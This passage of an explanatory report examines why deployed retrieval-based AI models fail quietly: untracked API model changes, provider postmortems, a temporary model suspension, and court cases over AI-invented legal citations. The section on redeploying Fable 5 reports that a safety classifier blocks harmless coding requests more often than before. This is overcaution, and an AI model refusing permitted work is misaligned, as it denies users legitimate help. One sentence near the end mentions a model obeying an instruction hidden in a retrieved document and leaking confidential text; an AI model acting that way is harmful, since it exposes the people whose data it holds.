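| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the file stays the same, but each host decides how to run it. Endpoints serving open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because they made up most of the endpoints, but their rate of change per endpoint was also about four times that of the other three providers combined. OpenAI's endpoints had no recorded changes, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Anthropic and Google were not among the ten providers tracked.

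Nobody has confirmed the 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or an improvement from a decline. But hourly checks of one endpoint cost only about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's rates, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a 100-question algebra test.

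*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return those probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely. At the lowest temperature, repeated requests then return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and only one of them comes back. The researchers found such prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested, which came from 34 providers. A company could use this kind of check as an alarm and run its own test questions only when the check detects a change.

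### Two accounts of degraded service

Providers sometimes publish what went wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that affected its models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, one bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The other two bugs, introduced in late August, interfered with token selection, so a few English questions got answers containing Thai characters.

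Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small calculation shows why a customer's tests would probably have missed it too:

fall in test score = share of requests affected × fall in accuracy on those requests

If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer, the score would have fallen by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points at the worst hour. Even the larger drop is within the margin of error of a 300-question test, which is about 3.4 points when the assistant is right 90% of the time. Some users were affected more than others, because once a request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18%, so two companies using the same model at the same time could have had quite different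 experiences.

User complaints eventually exposed the faults, but the early ones looked like the usual complaints, and Anthropic didn't start investigating until late August. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), silent changes like these usually take between a day and several weeks to notice.

Anthropic's April 2026 account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces another decline to the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming assistant, to reduce waiting times. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, but the update cleared it at every turn, which made the assistant forgetful. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing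 had shown no harm from that line, but when the company later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines one at a time, it found that the line lowered the score on one test by 3%. By 20 April, it had reversed or fixed all three changes.

Customers who called the models directly through the programming interface were unaffected, but those who had bought the finished assistant got every change, a drawback of leaving the wrapper to someone else. These are a provider's accounts of its own failures, and outsiders can't verify the assurance in the first that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand. They are still detailed enough to be useful, and both describe tests that passed while users were complaining.

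### Documents and questions that drift

A company's files change faster than models do. Sayyad (2026) argues in *Companies can build RAG in days* that before a team tries to improve search, it must know where each document came from, who owns it and when it was last updated. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy can also fall as the document collection grows.

Citation logs can reveal outdated sources without any action from users. If the wrapper records which file each answer cites, a short report can list every document still cited after its review date, ordered by number of citations. The 2022 handbook would appear on the list within weeks of the new policy taking effect. The report wouldn't flag the answer that left out the exception for new staff, because that answer cites the right document.

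The mix of questions changes as the users change. The assistant in the earlier example fails only on exceptions, and gets 40% of them wrong. When exceptions make up 5% of questions, its error rate is 2%. After a hiring round, when many staff are in their first year, exceptions might make up 20% of questions, and the error rate would rise to 8%. A fixed test set would still give the old score because the software hasn't changed. To notice the new mix, the company has to periodically sort a sample of recent questions by type and compare it with the test set.

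### Nineteen days without a model

Sometimes a model becomes unavailable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer the same day. Its other models kept working.

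The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days by the count in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, and Mythos 5 returned first to a limited set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

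The damage to companies was probably modest, since few would have moved a working assistant to a model that was three days old. Six months later, the same order would have done far more damage. A company that keeps its provider-specific code separate can redirect requests to another model within minutes, but Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests come to depend on one model's behaviour. If the replacement is untested, the assistant keeps running with an unknown error rate. It is safer to run the test set regularly on a second model before a replacement is needed.

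The restored service also differed from the original. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier, a small program that screens requests for misuse in hacking, flags harmless coding requests more often than before. When the system blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Niamh's question about leave would be unlikely to trigger the classifier, but an IT helpdesk assistant might get answers from two models under one name, so its logs should record which model wrote each answer.

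### Who may read the conversations

Most of these checks require somebody to read what staff typed, which can be sensitive. Niamh's question about parental leave may reveal a pregnancy before she has told her manager. HR staff are best able to grade the answer, but they are also the people she might least want reading her question. Removing her name helps little if the question mentions that she joined four months ago and nobody else in her office did.

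Anthropic ran into the same conflict in 2025. Its privacy rules slowed the search for bugs by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially ones users hadn't reported. Such rules protect users, but they also skew the sample towards answers that someone disliked, so engineers are least likely to see confident wrong answers that pleased the reader.

If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and HR turns down Niamh's application after 90, nobody can look up what the assistant told her or which file it used. Keeping logs longer means holding more private material. Changing models can also change how long an outside company holds employees' questions. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. At Bloomberg, data rules limited Kabra and colleagues to open-weight models in their tests.

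### Validation in drug manufacturing

Drug makers already have to prove that their computer systems work and keep working. *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, a September 2026 Pharmaceutical Online interview with the consultant Ulrich Köllisch, discusses how to do this for RAG. GxP is the industry's term for the official rules on good practice in manufacturing, laboratories and trials. Validation traditionally compares each output with a result fixed in advance, which Köllisch considers impossible when the same question can produce different answers.

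His model is visual inspection, in which people or cameras look for faulty products. No inspector catches every defect, so manufacturers validate the process statistically. For an assistant, this means setting an acceptable error rate before testing and then measuring against it, with stricter limits where a mistake could harm a patient. Niamh's employer could do the same with a test set that includes superseded policies and questions the files don't answer.

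Köllisch thinks the industry's guide to computerised systems, GAMP 5, still applies, but that the period after launch needs more attention than usual. He recommends controls on every step from choosing documents to writing the answer, an approved register of model versions, access limited by role, and audit records that link each response to its source material. With those records, an investigator could trace "16 weeks" to the 2022 handbook in a few minutes. Köllisch doesn't report any error rates, so his recommendations are expert advice rather than evidence that the controls work.

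A register of model versions can list only the changes a company knows about. The endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tracked in 2025 averaged one suspected change each about every 14 months. At Fireworks, the provider with the most frequent changes, the average was one every five or six months. Any of these changes could have altered a validated system without triggering a review. A manufacturer can avoid that by running an open-weight model on its own machines, where nobody else can change it.

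## Court cases and reported incidents

Some errors that users miss lead to court cases or news reports. These records can show what harm a single wrong answer caused and who bore the consequences, but they often contain little information about the software.

### Real sources, false quotations

John Farris pleaded guilty to drug charges in Kentucky and appealed his sentence to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court's opinion in *United States v. Farris*, issued on 3 April 2026, deals only with the conduct of his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe. A member of Howe's staff uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's assistant for lawyers, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and prepared the reply brief the same way.

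The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the sources Howe had cited, although all three sources exist. One quotation, attributed to the earlier case United States v. Washington, read "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". The judges looked for similar wording in other authorities and found none, so a mix-up between sources was unlikely. Howe's briefs also said the court in Washington had reversed a tougher sentence for a leadership role, when it had upheld it. The briefs misused a second case, United States v. Anthony, which was decided on a counting method that had no bearing on Farris's appeal.

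Howe admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he hadn't checked them properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the officials who handle discipline. Farris got a new lawyer, but his appeal had to start again with new briefs, more than five months after Howe filed the first one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026) dates that filing to 21 October 2025.

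Bloomberg's check for copied wording would probably have caught the quotations, since the judges found nothing similar in the sources, but it would have missed the misstated outcomes because those were in the brief's own words.

It is harder to tell how much of the fault was CoCounsel's, because the court published neither the first draft nor the passages CoCounsel had retrieved, and the draft went through six hours of editing before it became the brief. An outsider can't tell whether the search missed the relevant text, the model misread it, or Howe's edits made the account of the two cases worse. The case does show that a specialist legal product can be involved in this kind of error. *Commit or Abstain?* reports another case, in which a federal court reviewed filings in October 2026 whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

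### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to a British Columbia small-claims tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). The airline did not accept applications after the trip. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the correct rule, but Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare and applied six days later.

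Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and in February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still refused the refund. It argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for what a chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the website and customers had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another wasn't. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

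Nobody has established that an LLM was involved in this case, although people often cite it as an LLM hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's design, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it isn't clear whether the system used AI at all. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reply may well have been fixed text that was wrong or out of date. The decision also doesn't record how many other customers received the same reply and never complained.

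### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system behind its rules for penalising jobseekers was working as intended. Fortune (2025) reports that the department published Deloitte's report in July 2025, and that Chris Rudge, a researcher in welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the press to errors in it. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors, which is among the letters and e-mails the department later released (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

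The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. Their titles were close to those of her real work. The list also gave the wrong title for a real article about welfare conditions, which Deloitte had cited to support a point about software design. Fortune also reports an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte's staff apologised to the employment department and told it that the errors were poorly transcribed references. On 2 September, the firm wrote to the finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI tools for analysing computer code, and complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. It demanded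 a refund of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte paid. The refund was about 22% of the contract, which CFO Dive puts at about A$440,000. Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and maintained that its findings were unaffected.

The corrected report names a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Briefly's *Deloitte is giving the Australian government a partial refund*. But Deloitte's letter of 26 September links the tools that the department licensed and hosted to the technical part of the work, so the citations may have come from a different product. The letters don't name the product that handled the citations or indicate whether it searched for sources or wrote from memory, though the nearly correct titles look more like memory.

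### Google's summaries of two publishers

Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above search results, are a public form of RAG. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a summary that wrongly accused a German publishing house of running subscription scams and operating under shifting names. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating false claims of this kind about two publishers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court did not accept Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the summaries.

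LG München I (2026) treats AI Overviews as Google's own content, not mere search results. Google can therefore be liable for them in a way that a search engine in Germany normally isn't for the contents of the pages it lists. According to PPC Land (2026), the court pointed out that the summaries use new wording and include claims found in no source, which makes those claims ungrounded in the sense used earlier. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats them. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal.

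### What a count of 239 cases can show

On 18 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 for a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote for the court that Hersh had used AI for much or all of the brief. Hersh blamed publicly available versions of the cases, and when pressed named six services, including vLex and Casetext, which became part of CoCounsel. The court did not establish which product had produced the quotations, or whether it was one of these six.

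Elrod also cited a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, which then listed 239 cases of AI hallucination by lawyers in the United States. She took this as a sign that the problem was getting worse. Charlotin is much less worried. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) quotes him in November, when the database listed 2,334 cases of all kinds worldwide, as saying, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

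The database can't settle the disagreement. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains that it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A false citation enters only if somebody notices it and a court then writes about it:

recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share with a false citation × share of those that a court notices and writes about

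Suppose lawyers file a million documents drafted with AI, 1% contain a false citation, and courts notice and write about 2% of those. The database would gain 200 cases. If the error rate halved and courts noticed and wrote about 4% of the errors, it would still gain 200. The count tracks reliability only if the number of AI-drafted filings and the share of errors that courts notice and write about both stay fixed, and nobody has measured either.

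Courts also notice some kinds of error less often than others, since a misstated ruling is harder to spot than an invented case. Elrod observes that the errors are now often false quotations or statements attributed to real cases. This is roughly what one would expect from tools that retrieve real documents. In *Farris*, a careless file name helped the judges find the errors.

Software may change the share that courts notice. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs and added model-written summaries of rulings. A GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases found 84.4% of the faulty citations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of flags that are right, was only 55.0%. Together these figures imply that about 41% of its flags were right:

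share of flags that are right = (0.550 × 0.844) / (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) = 0.41

In ordinary filings, where faults are rarer than in the test, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. Courts that adopted such a tool would still uncover more errors, so the database would grow even if lawyers' work stayed the same.

Most entries in the database don't show which product failed. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, tallied what the 587 entries for US lawyers recorded as of October 2026.

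| AI tool recorded | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 |
| "Unidentified" | 145 |
| A named tool | 117 |

About 57 of the 117 cases mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These counts can't be used to compare reliability, because no one has published how many documents lawyers filed using each. If lawyers had filed 500,000 documents drafted with ChatGPT and 50,000 drafted with legal products, 57 and 35 cases would be rates of about one in 8,800 and one in 1,400. If the volumes were reversed, ChatGPT's rate would be far higher. The independent tests of legal products remain a better basis for comparing them.

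The trend is also hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall of 19%. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, but judges may also have stopped writing about something that has become routine, and recent decisions may take time to reach the database. *Commit or Abstain?* concludes that cases keep growing and cites a running total of 2,203. A running total can't show a decline, but 1,264 of those cases were from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. Liu and colleagues also report growth, but their count includes Charlotin's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

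*A Typology of Typos*, by Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park, measured the rate of defective citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports no spike in invalid citations. Roughly 6% were defective in every year, including the years before lawyers had generative AI. The steady rate doesn't show that AI errors are rare, because the researchers found it very hard to tell a hallucination from a human slip at that scale. If AI wrote a tenth of all citations and got 10% of them wrong, the overall rate would rise only from 6% to 6.4%, which would be easy to miss. The study is good evidence against a large increase in invented cases, but it can't detect a smaller one or show whether a valid citation supports the lawyer's claim.

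Databases of court filings also miss cases where a model follows an instruction hidden in a retrieved document and passes on confidential text.

### Who had to pay

In all these cases, the person or company that presented the text as its own was held responsible for it. Howe and Hersh answered to the courts, Air Canada to its customer, Deloitte to its client and Google to the publishers. None of the decisions required an outside AI supplier to pay. Thomson Reuters wasn't a party in *Farris*, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not name whoever built the chatbot. Google had built its own system, so the Munich ruling doesn't show how a court would divide liability between a vendor and a buyer.

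The cases differ on whether the reader should have checked the answers. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file, and the Sixth Circuit, citing the study by Magesh and colleagues, held that using a trusted supplier doesn't remove that duty. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify that a person had checked any AI text, but decided that existing duties were enough. Neither the airline's customer nor people searching on Google had to verify the answers. A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" is therefore likely to protect a company less when its assistant talks to the public than when professionals use it. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on two decisions, one from a small-claims tribunal and the other one that may not survive an appeal.

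Niamh's employer is somewhere in between. If she plans for 16 weeks of leave and then learns that she is entitled to 10, HR could reply that the current policy was on the intranet all along. Rivers would probably have rejected that argument, but he was applying Canadian law to an airline and its customer, and an Irish tribunal might treat an employer differently.

The direct penalties are often small. Of the 587 entries for US lawyers, 158 have a dollar figure, and Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. These sums include fines and fees paid to the other side, but not the cost to clients such as Farris. A lawyer's conduct afterwards can affect the penalty as much as the original error. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

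A buyer that wants its money back has to rely on its contract with the vendor, and none of these cases tested such a contract. It would also need to prove that the product, and not its own staff, caused the error. Howe could not easily have done that after editing the draft for six hours in the same file. A company can keep the assistant's original output and logs separately from the edited document. It can also require the vendor to hand over its own logs after an incident, which is much easier to negotiate before signing the contract than afterward.
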